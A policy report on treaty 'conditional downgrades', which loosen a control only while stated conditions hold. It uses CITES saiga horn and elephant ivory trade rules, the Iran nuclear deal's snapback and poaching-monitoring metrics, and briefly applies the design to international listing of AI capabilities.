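# Conditional downgrades: loosening treaty controls only while stated conditions hold

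## What a conditional downgrade is

The saiga is an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, and the males' horns are used in traditional Asian medicine. From 2019, a zero export quota barred commercial trade in wild saiga horn. In December 2025, the member governments of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, made an exception for Kazakhstan, where the herds had recovered. Kazakhstan may export up to 30 tons of horn from government stockpiles, but the treaty's Standing Committee, which guides CITES between full conferences, can stop the trade if a country breaks the rules or the trade proves harmful to saiga (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service notice to wildlife traders, *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II*, 2026).

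That arrangement is a conditional downgrade. A control list is the annex, appendix or schedule of a treaty that names what the treaty controls and how strictly. A downgrade moves an item to a looser level of control without removing it from the list. A conditional downgrade lasts only while stated conditions hold, and the old control returns if they fail. An ordinary downgrade has no such clause. At the same conference, the parties moved the Guadalupe fur seal, whose numbers had grown, from the stricter CITES list to the looser one, and the entry has no provision for moving it back. If the seal declines again, some government will have to propose the strict listing again and win a vote on it.

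### How a control list normally changes

CITES has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025). Appendix I lists species that face extinction and that trade affects or may affect. Appendix II lists species that could come to face extinction if their trade were unregulated. Exports of both require a permit from the exporting country, whose scientific authority must first advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. Appendix I species also need an import permit. Article III, in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), allows that permit only if the specimen will not be used for "primarily commercial purposes". Moving a species from Appendix I to Appendix II therefore opens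 a commercial market.

An annotation is a binding note that can set finer limits within a listing by specifying which population, product or quantity the looser rule covers. The saiga has been on Appendix II since 1995, according to *Review of Saturday, November 29, 2025* (2025), an account of the conference by the French conservation group Robin des Bois. Trade in saiga closed in 2019 and reopened in 2025 through the annotation alone, so a downgrade does not require a change of appendix.

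Article XV requires a vote of the parties to change an appendix or an annotation. A government must send its proposal to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, at least 150 days before a conference. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the parties voting yes or no support it, and the change takes effect 90 days after the conference. The same rule applies to loosening and tightening controls. The CITES Secretariat has told CMS, the separate convention on migratory species, that only the Conference can amend the saiga annotation.

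This is a poor instrument for a government that wants to restore a control quickly. Conferences come every two to three years. If customs officers had found in mid-2026 that poached horn was passing as legal horn, the next regular conference would have been about two years away, and any new rule would have taken a further 90 days to apply. A faster route is an extraordinary conference, which a third of the parties can call. Any party can also propose an amendment by post, which takes about six months if nobody objects: 60 days for comments, 30 for objections and 90 before entry into force. A single objection triggers a postal vote, and unless at least half of the parties reply within 60 days, the proposal waits for the next conference.

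A minority can also block an Appendix I listing. In 2025 Tajikistan proposed one for the striped hyena and won 75 votes to 47, with 13 abstentions. The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds of the 122 votes cast, or 82. (Robin des Bois gives the threshold as 90, which counts the abstentions.) Tajikistan settled for Appendix II. In 2019 Mongolia and the United States proposed Appendix I for the saiga, but Russia and Kazakhstan objected and the proposal fell, according to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP 2019* (2019). Kazakhstan, which later asked for the trade to reopen, therefore had a say in whether the stricter control was adopted. A party that opposes a listing and is outvoted can also enter a reservation within the 90 days, after which it counts as a non-member for trade in that species.

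Tightening is still possible. The 2025 conference moved eleven entries from Appendix II up to Appendix I, including the whale shark and the oceanic whitetip shark. But changing the list takes a two-thirds majority, which favors existing listings. Namibia's request that year to sell its stocks of raw ivory lost by 22 votes to 81. Governments have a reason to be cautious about such requests apart from their merits, because once they loosen a control, little more than a third of the voters can stop them from restoring it.

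A conditional downgrade addresses that worry because the vote that loosens the control also sets the terms for restoring it. A stop by the Standing Committee gives no country a new chance to opt out, on a plain reading of Article XV, because it is not an amendment. The terms can be negotiated before the vote. Kazakhstan added safeguards to its proposal after talks with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and the proposal then passed in committee by 111 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions, according to The Times of Central Asia. It is impossible to know whether it would have failed without the safeguards.

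### The Iran nuclear deal

The other main precedent comes from arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, four of them with sanctions. Its central demand was that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. By the American account in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent. Iran was also to export any enriched uranium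 above 300 kilograms, rebuild its reactor at Arak to an agreed design and accept wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Resolution 2231 ended the UN's nuclear sanctions once the agency had verified Iran's first steps, which it did on 16 January 2016. Limits on arms sales stayed for five years and limits on missile transfers for eight, and the United States kept sanctions of its own. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the year after. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring the UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

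### The parts of the design

The saiga rule and the Iran deal have little in common as subjects, but the same six parts make up both.

| Part | Saiga horn | UN sanctions on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Old control | Zero export quota for wild specimens in commercial trade | Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010 |
| Looser rule | Up to 30 tons of Kazakh government horn until the next conference | Termination of those resolutions, with some limits kept for a time |
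| Condition | Exporters and importers comply, and the trade does saiga no proven harm | Iran performs its nuclear commitments |
| Monitor | CITES Secretariat | IAEA |
| Trigger | Standing Committee decision on a proposal from the Secretariat | A complaint by a state in the deal, then 30 days without a Council resolution to continue relief |
| Reversion | Trade stops, in part or completely | The earlier resolutions apply again |

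The trigger is the act, date, number or event that starts the return of the old control, and the reversion is the return itself. The trigger is separate from the condition, because in both cases a condition can fail without the old control returning. The rule allows the Standing Committee to stop the horn trade but does not oblige it to. The IAEA could report that Iran had broken a limit, but sanctions could return only after a government in the deal chose to complain to the Council. The looser rule is meant to last only while the conditions hold, but in practice it lasts until somebody with the power to end it does so, or until its time runs out.

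A reversion does not always restore every restriction. Resolution 2231 exempted contracts signed before the sanctions returned, provided that they were consistent with the deal and with the UN resolutions. Exempting earlier contracts in this way is called grandfathering.

### Four legal forms

Drafters can write the looser rule in four ways, and the choice decides what becomes of the old control in the meantime.

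The mildest conditional downgrade is suspension. The old control stays in law, but nobody applies it until the suspension ends. The first UN sanctions on Iran, imposed by Resolution 1737 in 2006, allowed for this. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the Security Council was to suspend or terminate the sanctions if Iran complied, which it would judge from an IAEA report. A suspension was to last as long as Iran kept enrichment halted. Iran did not halt enrichment, and the Council added sanctions instead.

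Termination with a reinstatement clause goes further, and Resolution 2231 is the model. It ended the earlier resolutions and set out how they would come back into force. This kind of relief is presumably more valuable to the state that receives it, since the old control no longer exists in law. However, the clause must specify exactly which texts come back, and the enforcement machinery is dismantled in the meantime. Spain's ambassador told the Council in 2015 that his delegation would be happy to see the 1737 Committee, which oversaw the sanctions, disappear. The clause in Resolution 2231 was a snapback, a reversion that takes effect unless a body votes to stop it. It also used a reverse veto, a voting rule under which one veto blocks the continuation of relief, so a single permanent member of the Council could bring the sanctions back.

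When a permission lapses unless renewed, inaction restores the control. Kazakhstan's saiga quota runs until the next conference, where the parties are to review it and consider further trade "based on a revised proposal". The wording is loose, but it most naturally means that exports stop unless the parties agree on something new. The Iran deal's deadline worked the other way. If no state had complained in time, the power to reinstate the sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025, making the relief permanent. The three European governments started the reinstatement process with 51 days left.

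The fourth form is a listing that covers only some populations or products. African elephants are on Appendix I, except for those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which are on Appendix II for a short list of goods such as hides, hair and non-commercial hunting trophies. All other goods from those four populations, including raw ivory, fall under Appendix I rules. Such a listing depends on someone being able to tell the goods apart. Robin des Bois reported that when southern African states proposed taking their giraffes off Appendix II in 2025, Senegal and Benin asked how anyone would tell a Namibian giraffe's femur from a Kenyan one.

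A partial listing specifies where the looser rule applies but not when it ends, so it is not conditional on its own. The saiga entry covers one country's horn, has an end date, and includes a stop clause that lets a committee end it early. The elephant entry has a similar stop clause, which makes it conditional.

### Conduct conditions and outside conditions

A conduct condition is one that the party that benefits from the looser rule can keep or break by its own actions. Iran's commitment to export enriched uranium beyond a stock of 300 kilograms was one, because the size of the stock depended on how much Iran chose to produce and ship.

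An outside condition concerns the state of the world, which that party does not control alone. The saiga rule contains one, since the committee may stop the trade on proof that it harms the saiga population. That condition could fail even if Kazakhstan marked every horn and supervised every shipment. Mongolia, which also has saiga, warned the conference that customs officers cannot tell Mongolian horn from Kazakh horn, and that legal sales would stimulate demand and so increase poaching. In the Wildlife Conservation Society's statement *CITES CoP20 Decision Allows International Trade in Saiga Horn* (2025), a scientist raised the same concern about the Mongolian herd. The condition covers only harm caused by the trade. Disease killed roughly 200,000 saiga in 2015, and a repeat would not by itself allow the committee to stop the trade.

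A party that loses its relief under a conduct condition could have kept it by behaving differently, but when an outside condition fails, the old control can return even for a party that did everything asked of it. Reimposing the control on such a party is defensible where the purpose is to prevent harm, though it gives the party less reason to spend money on compliance, because it could comply and still lose its permission.

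### What a downgrade of an AI capability would mean

No treaty in force lists AI capabilities, so there is no international control on one to downgrade. Anyone designing such an arrangement has to work from draft treaties, company practice and existing law. A treaty could, for example, ban AI systems that can break into computer systems without human help, allow them only under licence, or merely require developers to report them. A downgrade would move that ability from banned to licensed, or from licensed to reported. The Iran deal included a step of the first sort, letting Iran buy certain goods with both civil and nuclear uses through a channel that reviewed each proposed sale. An AI entry would have to specify a test and a threshold, because somebody has to measure a capability. A wildlife entry usually doesn't need these, since customs officers can recognise most species.

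Both kinds of condition carry over to AI. Safeguards are the protections that a developer builds into or around its AI system, so a duty to maintain them is a conduct condition for that developer. Defences are protections in the wider world against misuse of the capability, such as patched software or screened DNA orders. Software firms, hospitals and DNA suppliers in many countries would have to maintain these, so a requirement that defences hold would be an outside condition. A developer with faultless safeguards could lose its looser rule because others had not installed patches.

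## Conditions written into a treaty list: elephants and saiga under CITES

In 1994 the CITES parties adopted Resolution Conf. 9.24, which sets the criteria for moving species up and down the treaty's lists. Annex 4 contains the rules for loosening a listing. The rules below are from the 2013 text, CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*. The parties revised the resolution again in 2016, and the law database ECOLEX lists that revision as active in its entry for CITES's *Criterios para enmendar los Apéndices I y II* (1994).

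### How a species leaves Appendix I

If the parties are unsure how a species is faring or how trade affects it, the annex's first rule requires them to act in the interest of the species' conservation and adopt measures proportionate to the risk.

The parties may not move a species straight from Appendix I to no listing. They must first move it to Appendix II and monitor the impact of trade for at least two intervals between conferences, which in practice means four to six years. The 2025 conference did delete one animal directly from Appendix I, the Caribbean monk seal, but Mexico proposed this because the seal is probably extinct, according to Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025), in *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties*.

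To move down to Appendix II, a species must no longer meet the biological criteria for Appendix I, which cover small populations, restricted ranges and marked declines. The move also needs one of these safeguards:

- There is no international demand for the species, and moving it would neither stimulate trade in another Appendix I species nor cause enforcement problems for one.
- Demand is likely, but the Conference is satisfied that the countries where the species lives apply the treaty's permit rules and enforce them.
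- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure that the Conference approves, and effective enforcement controls are in place.

Ranching, in which farmers raise animals taken young from the wild, has a separate route. A government that has entered a reservation against a species' Appendix I listing cannot propose moving the species to Appendix II unless it agrees to drop the reservation within 90 days of the proposal's adoption. Otherwise it could remain exempt from the strict rule while asking everyone else to relax it.

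The special measure makes a conditional downgrade possible. Argentina proposed one in 2025 for Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer. The United States objected to gaps in the information on the Bolivian trees, and the proposal fell just short in committee, with 69 votes for and 38 against. Argentina reopened it in plenary with a zero export quota for wild plants in commercial trade, and the parties adopted it by consensus. Bolivia had argued that the zero quota would leave time for population studies. Canada's proposal to move the peregrine falcon to Appendix II failed by 61 votes to 74 despite the same concession.

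Annex 4 attaches a review procedure only to transfers that rely on a quota or special measure. If a government learns that an exporting country is ignoring its quota, it informs the Secretariat, which tries to settle the matter. If the Secretariat fails, it informs the Standing Committee, which consults the exporting country. The Standing Committee may then recommend that all parties suspend trade with that country in CITES-listed species, ask the Depositary Government, Switzerland, to prepare a proposal to return the population to Appendix I, or do both. The procedure is shorter when one of the treaty's two scientific committees, one for animals and one for plants, reviews a quota and finds compliance problems or potential harm to the species. That committee must ask Switzerland to propose a remedy.

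The wording does not confine the suspension to the species in question, so a country that overshot its quota for one reptile could lose its trade in orchids too. However, the committee can only recommend a suspension. During the 2025 conference's work on compliance procedures, the United States proposed an amendment to reflect that the committee's recommendations are non-binding (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025, *CITES CoP20 Highlights*). A return to Appendix I takes the same two-thirds vote as any other tightening, so the procedure can ensure that someone drafts a relisting proposal but not that it passes.

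### The elephant sales

The parties put all African elephants on Appendix I in 1989, which closed the legal international market in their ivory. In 1997, at a conference in Harare, they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II. Resolution Conf. 9.24 generally advises against splitting a species between appendices because of the enforcement problems, but it accepts splits by national or regional population, such as this one.

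Under Resolution Conf. 10.9, a Panel of Experts reviews every proposal to move an African elephant population from Appendix I to Appendix II, a step CITES does not require for other species. The panel considers the population's size and trends, how it is managed, the threats to it, and whether controls on ivory are adequate.

Decision 10.1, which the parties adopted with the 1997 transfer, set conditions for exporting raw ivory. The three governments had to remedy the weaknesses that the experts had found in their enforcement, withdraw their reservations, commit to cooperating against smuggling, and set up ways to put ivory revenue back into elephant conservation. The decision also called for international systems to monitor illegal killing and illegal trade. The Secretariat was to verify all of this, and the Standing Committee had to agree that the three countries had met the conditions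 before any raw ivory could be exported.

Decision 10.1 also required the committee to agree, before any sale, on a mechanism to halt trade and immediately transfer the populations back to Appendix I. A breach of the conditions could trigger it, as could an escalation of poaching or illegal trade caused by the legal trade. The design therefore already combined a condition on conduct with one on outside events. But the committee could not have moved the populations back on its own, because a transfer would still have needed a vote of the parties.

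The committee declared the conditions met in February 1999, and that April the three countries sold nearly 50 tonnes of ivory to Japanese traders. South Africa's elephants moved to Appendix II in 2000, but the listing did not allow exports of raw ivory.

In 2002 the parties approved further ivory sales of 20 tonnes from Botswana, 10 from Namibia and 30 from South Africa, and rejected a request from Zimbabwe. This time they wrote the conditions into the annotation. The ivory had to come from registered government stocks, excluding seized tusks and tusks of unknown origin. It could go only to countries whose domestic controls the Secretariat had verified. Each seller could make only one shipment, and the proceeds had to go to elephant conservation and to communities living in or near elephant range. No sale could take place before May 2004 or before the programme Monitoring the Illegal Killing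 of Elephants (MIKE) had reported baseline data on elephant numbers and poaching.

The same annotation allowed the Standing Committee to stop the trade if it harmed other elephant populations. Showing such harm required the baseline, which recorded how much poaching there had been before the sale.

In October 2006 the committee accepted Japan as a buyer but found the baseline data incomplete, so the 60 tonnes stayed in storage. This refusal is the best evidence from the elephant case that a condition can hold up a trade that its sponsors want. The wording of the condition probably explains much of the refusal. Trade could not begin until the committee declared that the conditions were met, so governments opposed to the sale only had to point to missing data. Under a stop clause, they would have had to win a decision to end the trade, because it continues until the committee stops it.

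The refusal ended about eight months later, in June 2007 at The Hague, when the committee accepted the baseline and cleared the 60 tonnes for sale. African governments then negotiated a larger deal, which the Conference adopted. Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe could make a single sale of all the eligible government ivory they had registered by 31 January 2007. In return, the parties would accept no new proposals to trade ivory from the populations already on Appendix II until nine years after that sale. The four countries held their auctions in October and November 2008, and Chinese and Japanese buyers bought about 102 tonnes for about $15 million. Whether the sale increased poaching is still disputed.

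### The moratorium and the missing procedure

The nine-year moratorium covered only populations already on Appendix II, so Tanzania and Zambia could still ask in 2010 to move their own elephants there and then sell ivory. The parties rejected the proposals on their merits.

The condition was also odd because the relief was a single sale. Once the ivory had shipped, the sellers had received everything the deal gave them, so a government that then broke its side had nothing left to lose under it. Namibia and Zimbabwe brought ivory proposals to the 2016 conference, about a year before the moratorium ended. Both countries' proposals failed because the other parties voted them down, not because of the moratorium.

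Under the 2007 bargain, the Standing Committee also had until the 2013 conference to propose a standing procedure for deciding on ivory trade, so that the parties would not have to fight over each request from scratch. It missed the deadline, and the parties gave it three more years. A procedure was hard to draft because southern African governments wanted one that could lead to sales, while many others did not want one that implied sales would resume. In 2016 the parties voted against extending the work, and it lapsed.

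CITES has no agreed test for whether a country may sell ivory. A government can improve its enforcement, count its elephants and register its tusks, and still not know whether that will be enough. This uncertainty weakens the incentive that a conditional downgrade is supposed to create.

### What the elephant entry allows now

The elephant annotation that took effect on 5 March 2026 begins with the words "For the exclusive purpose of allowing", and a list of permissions follows. In the text that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service circulated, the four populations may supply:

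- hunting trophies for non-commercial purposes
- live animals to "appropriate and acceptable destinations"
- hides, hair and leather goods
- for Namibia, ekipas (traditional ivory ornaments), if individually marked, certified and set in finished jewellery, for non-commercial purposes
- for Zimbabwe, ivory carvings for non-commercial purposes

Under the stop clause, the Standing Committee can halt this trade, in whole or in part, if an exporting or importing country breaks the rules, or if there is proof that the trade has harmed other elephant populations. Because the clause is limited to "other" populations, it does not cover harm to the exporting country's own herd. That harm is left to the ordinary permit rules, which require scientific advice for each export.

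The last sentence treats all "specimens" not on the list as Appendix I goods, although the animal itself stays in Appendix II. This is useful for anyone drafting a partial downgrade, because the strict rule is the default and any product the drafters forgot to mention stays under control.

The wording of this sentence was disputed at the 2025 conference. Botswana had proposed giving the four populations the same conditions for trade in live elephants. Until then, Namibia and South Africa could send theirs only to conservation programmes in the wild. Senegal and Niger preferred "parts and derivatives" to "specimens". The Secretariat pointed out that this change would put live elephants under less stringent rules, presumably because a live elephant is a specimen but not a part. Appendix I controls would no longer have applied to a live elephant bound for an unsuitable zoo. Senegal agreed to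 keep "specimens", and the parties adopted the amended proposal. Niger, supported by Kenya and Senegal, had also asked for a definition of "appropriate and acceptable destinations". The text in the American notice doesn't include one, but another resolution, Conf. 11.20, defines the phrase.

The conference also recognised African elephants as two species. The whole genus is now listed on Appendix I, except for the savanna elephants of the four countries.

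### What the saiga entry allows

The saiga did not have to pass the Annex 4 tests in 2025, because it was already on Appendix II and only its zero quota prevented trade. But its new annotation resembles the elephant conditions of 2002, and the stop clause is nearly identical. The differences mostly favour the exporter.

| | Ivory sales approved in 2002 | Saiga horn trade approved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
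| Eligible stock | Registered government ivory; no seized tusks, none of unknown origin | Government-owned whole horns from Kazakhstan, stockpiled and marked |
| Check on controls | Secretariat, consulting the Standing Committee | Secretariat and Kazakhstan, consulting the committee through its Chair |
| Permission to start | Standing Committee agrees that the conditions hold | No separate committee decision |
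| Quantity | 60 tonnes, one shipment per seller | 30 tons in total until the next conference |
| Use of proceeds | Elephant conservation and local communities only | No rule in the annotation |

Kazakhstan writes the marking and traceability requirements for its own saiga horns. It also verifies, jointly with the Secretariat, that sufficient controls are "already in place" at home and in the importing countries, and it supervises the first shipment to each new trading partner. The annotation appears to require both Kazakhstan and the Secretariat to be satisfied, so the Secretariat's role in the verification is a real check. But the full Standing Committee, which held up the ivory sales in 2006 for lack of data, makes no equivalent decision about the horn.

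The marking will be a large job. Robin des Bois reports an average weight of 200 grams per horn, so 30 tons is about 150,000 horns.

The conference added reporting duties in a separate decision. According to InforMEA's *Saiga antelopes (Saiga spp.)*, Kazakhstan and the other countries with saiga should report to the Standing Committee's 82nd meeting on how well monitoring of the horn trade works and how the revenue helps conservation and local communities. They should also monitor the wild herds regularly and evaluate the trade's effect on them. The countries therefore have to report on how the proceeds are used, whereas in 2002 the use of proceeds was a condition of the sale.

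### The 2025 votes

Kazakhstan was one of several governments that asked to open or widen a trade at the 2025 conference. Namibia made three requests, one for elephant ivory and two for rhinoceros horn. The parties voted on all four requests in committee on 29 November, and the plenary confirmed the results on 4 and 5 December. Harris and colleagues give the figures.

| Proposal | What it would allow | For | Against | Abstaining |
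|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saiga, Kazakhstan | Up to 30 tons of government horn, with added safeguards | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| White rhinoceros, Namibia | Horn stocks, live animals and trophies to verified partners, up to 200 kg a year | 31 | 70 | 18 |
| Black rhinoceros, Namibia | Move to Appendix II, with sale of registered horn | 28 | 80 | 9 |
| African elephant, Namibia | Sale of registered raw ivory, with all annotations removed | 22 | 81 | 14 |

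The ivory proposal was the least conditional of the four. Namibia wanted to delete every annotation on its population, which would have removed the stop clause along with the ban on raw ivory. That may have lost it some votes, but probably not many, because the white rhinoceros proposal did only slightly better with verified partners and a yearly limit, conditions much like those Kazakhstan accepted.

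The animals' recovery is a better but incomplete explanation. Kazakhstan's saiga went from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025, and Harris and colleagues quote an observer who called it "one of the strongest cases seen yet for regulated trade". Namibia's elephants and rhinos have also recovered, though less dramatically, and Harris and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether that was the difference. They also report that many parties had the 2008 ivory sale in mind, and that some blame it for increasing poaching and providing cover for illegal trade.

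The number of worried neighbours also seems to matter. Kenya, Benin, Niger and other countries with elephants or rhinos argued that legal sales from healthy herds would stimulate demand and endanger weaker herds elsewhere. Mongolia made much the same argument about saiga, but few other countries joined it. Parties on the other side complained that countries were being punished for conserving their wildlife well, since trade restrictions are supposed to end when a population recovers.

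### What the wording leaves open

Both stop clauses require "proven" detrimental impacts, but neither sets a standard of proof or specifies who must provide the proof. The 1997 mechanism required an escalation in poaching or smuggling caused by the legal trade, which was already hard to show. The present wording looks no easier to meet. It is also hard to reconcile with Annex 4, under which the parties are supposed to favour conservation when they are uncertain, because a stop clause lets trade continue while the harm is uncertain.

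The saiga clause also leaves unclear which animals it covers, because it refers to harm to "the saiga population". CITES's *Saiga antelopes (Saiga spp.)* (2025), a report by Kazakhstan to the Standing Committee, treats saiga as two species, *Saiga tatarica* and *Saiga borealis*, and the Mongolian animals belong to the second under the treaty's naming. The annotation is in the entry for *Saiga tatarica*, so Kazakhstan could argue that harm to the Mongolian herd falls outside the clause. Mongolia would answer that the herd most at risk is the obvious one to protect. The elephant clause avoids this problem by referring to "other elephant populations", and the saiga drafters could have used similar wording.

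The point matters in practice because Kazakhstan's herd is now so large. It passed 4.6 million in June 2026 (Raimbekova 2026, *Kazakhstan's Saiga Population Surpasses 4.6 Million*). A herd growing so quickly could lose many animals to poaching without visibly declining. If the clause covers only Kazakh saiga, its outside condition will probably hold until the 30 tons run out.

The saiga annotation also sets loose rules on stock. It has no cut-off date for registration, unlike the 2007 ivory deal, whose cut-off stopped governments from adding to their registered stock after learning that a sale was coming. It also allows seized horns, although the ivory rules excluded seized tusks. A horn that Kazakh police take from a poacher becomes government property, and the text alone would allow the government to mark and sell it, provided that it originated in Kazakhstan.

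WCS described the limit as 10,000 kilograms of horn a year for three years, but the annotation gives only the 30-ton total, so all of it could be exported in the first year. If that happened, the committee would have no exports left to halt under the stop clause.

Timing is also a problem. The Standing Committee met in November 2023 and then not until February 2025. It deferred 17 agenda items at the first meeting and eight substantial issues at the second, even with an extra day. The evaluation of the trade's effect on wild saiga is due at the next full conference, in Panama in 2028. By then the 30-ton permission will be up for review anyway. Monitoring data on the herds should reach the Animals Committee sooner, but the study most relevant to "proven detrimental impacts" may arrive too late to be used under the clause.

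The two entries may differ in who can start the process. In the American notice, only the saiga clause opens with "On a proposal from the Secretariat". If that is the official wording, the committee can act on elephants on its own initiative but has to wait for the Secretariat on saiga. Neither clause gives the exporter a right to a hearing, although Annex 4 provides one before a recommended suspension. Neither clause has a rule for restarting a trade that the committee has stopped, so it is unclear whether the committee could lift its own decision or the exporter would need a new vote of the parties. The answer could affect how much an exporter would spend on fixing a breach.

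### Whether anyone has used the stop power

The Standing Committee appears never to have used the stop clause in either entry. In 2006 it refused to let a sale begin, which can be mistaken for a use of the clause.

The committee has not ordered a stop, but this is weak evidence about whether it would be willing to. The ivory sales of 1999 and 2008 were single events, so evidence that a sale had increased poaching could only emerge after the ivory had been delivered, when there was no trade left to halt. The clause therefore gave less protection against ivory sales, which worried people most, than against the continuing and much less contentious trade in hides, hair and trophies.

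Saiga horn is a better test, because exports can run over several shipments and the committee could halt the later ones, but so far there has been little to halt. In August 2026 the Kazakh state company Zhasyl Damu put one tonne of horn up for auction at a starting price of about $2.6 million, according to *Тонну рогов сайгака выставили на торги в Алматы*, a report by Радио Азаттык, Radio Free Europe's Kazakh service. On 14 September a Kazakh company, Kiik Prom, won a tonne at auction with a bid of 1.27 billion tenge, or about $2.8 million. Kiik Prom, which had brought in a Chinese pharmaceutical company as an investor, says it signed the protocol the same day. Zhasyl Damu did not sign by the deadline, and Kiik Prom complained to the Prosecutor General. *Скандал вокруг рогов сайгака*, a report of 29 October by the Kazakh news outlet Ак Жайык, adds that Zhasyl Damu gave no reason.

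Illegal trade has continued. Ак Жайык's *Пытались вывезти в Китай 620 рогов сайги* reports that in October border guards at Khorgos, on the Chinese frontier, intercepted 620 saiga horns worth more than 180 million tenge (about $400,000). That seizure would not be enough to trigger the stop clause. Chinese authorities seized 2,099 horns in March 2021, when the export quota was zero, so smuggling on this scale does not prove that the new rule has made illegal trade worse.

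## Finding out that a condition has failed

A clause that restores a control works only if somebody can tell that its condition has failed. This requires a measure (a number or fact that shows whether the condition holds) and a baseline from before the parties loosened the control. Reports must arrive often enough for someone to act on them. The clause also needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure the deciding body must be. The burden of proof is separate and determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

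The two monitoring systems that the 1997 ivory decision called for are now in place. MIKE counts killed elephants and the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) records seized ivory, but neither covers saiga. Both are supposed to track trends and help assess whether CITES decisions affect poaching and smuggling (Burn, Underwood and Blanc, *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants*, 2011).

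### Counting killed elephants

Rangers at MIKE sites fill in a form for each elephant carcass they find, recording the likely cause of death, the state of decay and what happened to the tusks. There are 69 sites in Africa and 30 in Asia, according to CITES's *Report on the Implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025). Patrols find only some of the dead animals, so MIKE relies on a ratio, the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE:

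PIKE = illegally killed carcasses found ÷ all carcasses found

Unlike a simple count, PIKE stays the same if rangers patrol twice as much and find twice as many carcasses of every kind, or if the herd doubles. But this advantage holds only if rangers are equally likely to find a poached elephant and one that died naturally. *Drivers and facilitators of the illegal killing of elephants* notes that poached animals can be easier to detect in some habitats.

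Natural deaths are a larger problem, because PIKE is the number of poached carcasses divided by all carcasses found. In 2009 a drought killed many elephants in the Laikipia-Samburu area of Kenya. Poached carcasses there rose from 96 to 151, but total carcasses reached 566, compared with the usual 160 or so, and PIKE fell markedly (*Using Poaching Levels and Elephant Distribution to Assess the Conservation Efficacy*). Under a clause tied to PIKE, that year could have counted as an improvement.

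PIKE also depends on how deaths are classified. MIKE counts a death of unknown cause as not illegal, so PIKE rises if better-trained rangers identify more causes. Some of the killings counted as illegal have nothing to do with ivory. In Asia in 2023, conflict between people and elephants accounted for 30 carcasses, and CITES reports that 30 per cent of such deaths were recorded as illegal. That would be nine of the 18 illegal killings recorded in Asia that year.

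PIKE depends on how it is calculated. Rangers in Africa reported 1,725 carcasses for 2023 and classed 283 as illegal kills, a proportion of 0.16. The official PIKE estimate for the continent was more than twice that, at 0.39 (95 per cent interval 0.33 to 0.44). The official model does not weight sites by elephant population, whereas sites with many carcasses dominate the simple total. Hauenstein, Kshatriya and colleagues (2019), in *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption*, suggest that those sites may find more carcasses because they have more resources, and so tend to have less poaching. A clause that set a limit on PIKE without specifying the calculation would leave the parties arguing over which figure applied.

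The sites are not a random sample of the places where elephants live, as Burn and colleagues acknowledge. The results also arrive late. The 2023 figures went to the Standing Committee in February 2025, when some of the carcasses they were based on were already two years old.

### Counting seized ivory

TRAFFIC, a conservation group that monitors the wildlife trade, manages the ETIS database with the CITES Secretariat. The records go back to 1989. Governments must report each seizure within 90 days, or by the end of the following March, according to World Trade Scanner's *CITES Urges Countries to Report All Ivory Seizures for 2025*.

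Only 68 of the 185 parties reported for 2023, and 30 of those reported no seizures. The database gained 1,390 seizures for the year, with a combined weight of 18.2 tonnes, up from 17.0 tonnes in 2022. About 7 of the 18.2 tonnes came from one shipment from Angola that Vietnamese authorities seized.

An increase in seizures is hard to interpret because it can reflect more smuggling or better policing. The ETIS analysts try to correct for this with a law enforcement ratio, which compares what a country seizes itself with what others seize after the ivory has passed through it. The correction needs information about trade routes, but CITES found that only about half of the records in its latest analysis included any. Only 34 per cent of ivory records from 2008 to 2023 gave both the weight and the number of pieces.

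Governments also have reason to worry that their reports will count against them. CITES uses ETIS data to decide which countries need closer oversight, and in a decision listed in the Ecolex database it asked for an explanation of how the method avoids "penalising successful seizure activities". The same worry would apply to any conditional downgrade that relied on reports from the country that benefits from it.

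### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

The 2008 ivory sale was the first real test of this monitoring. Nobody could measure the effect of the 1999 sale because the Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE) programme did not yet exist. By 2008, MIKE had about five years of usable data.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, treated the legal ivory sale as an experiment. Legal ivory might satisfy buyers who would otherwise have bought poached ivory, but it might also make ivory more respectable or give smugglers cover. In China, dealers sold legal carvings but kept the carvings' official identity cards, which they then used to pass off carvings made from smuggled tusks as legal.

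The two researchers used 562 yearly PIKE figures from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013. Their event study looks for a sudden change at the date of the event, on the assumption that other influences change more smoothly. The event was the Standing Committee's approval of China as a buyer in July 2008. The committee had split six to six on China's request a year earlier, so poachers could not easily have predicted the approval. In simplified form, the main model is:

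PIKE = site average + trend × year + (jump + change in trend × year) × after + error

The term "after" is 0 before 2008 and 1 from 2008 on. The site average removes lasting differences between sites, and the "jump" is the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

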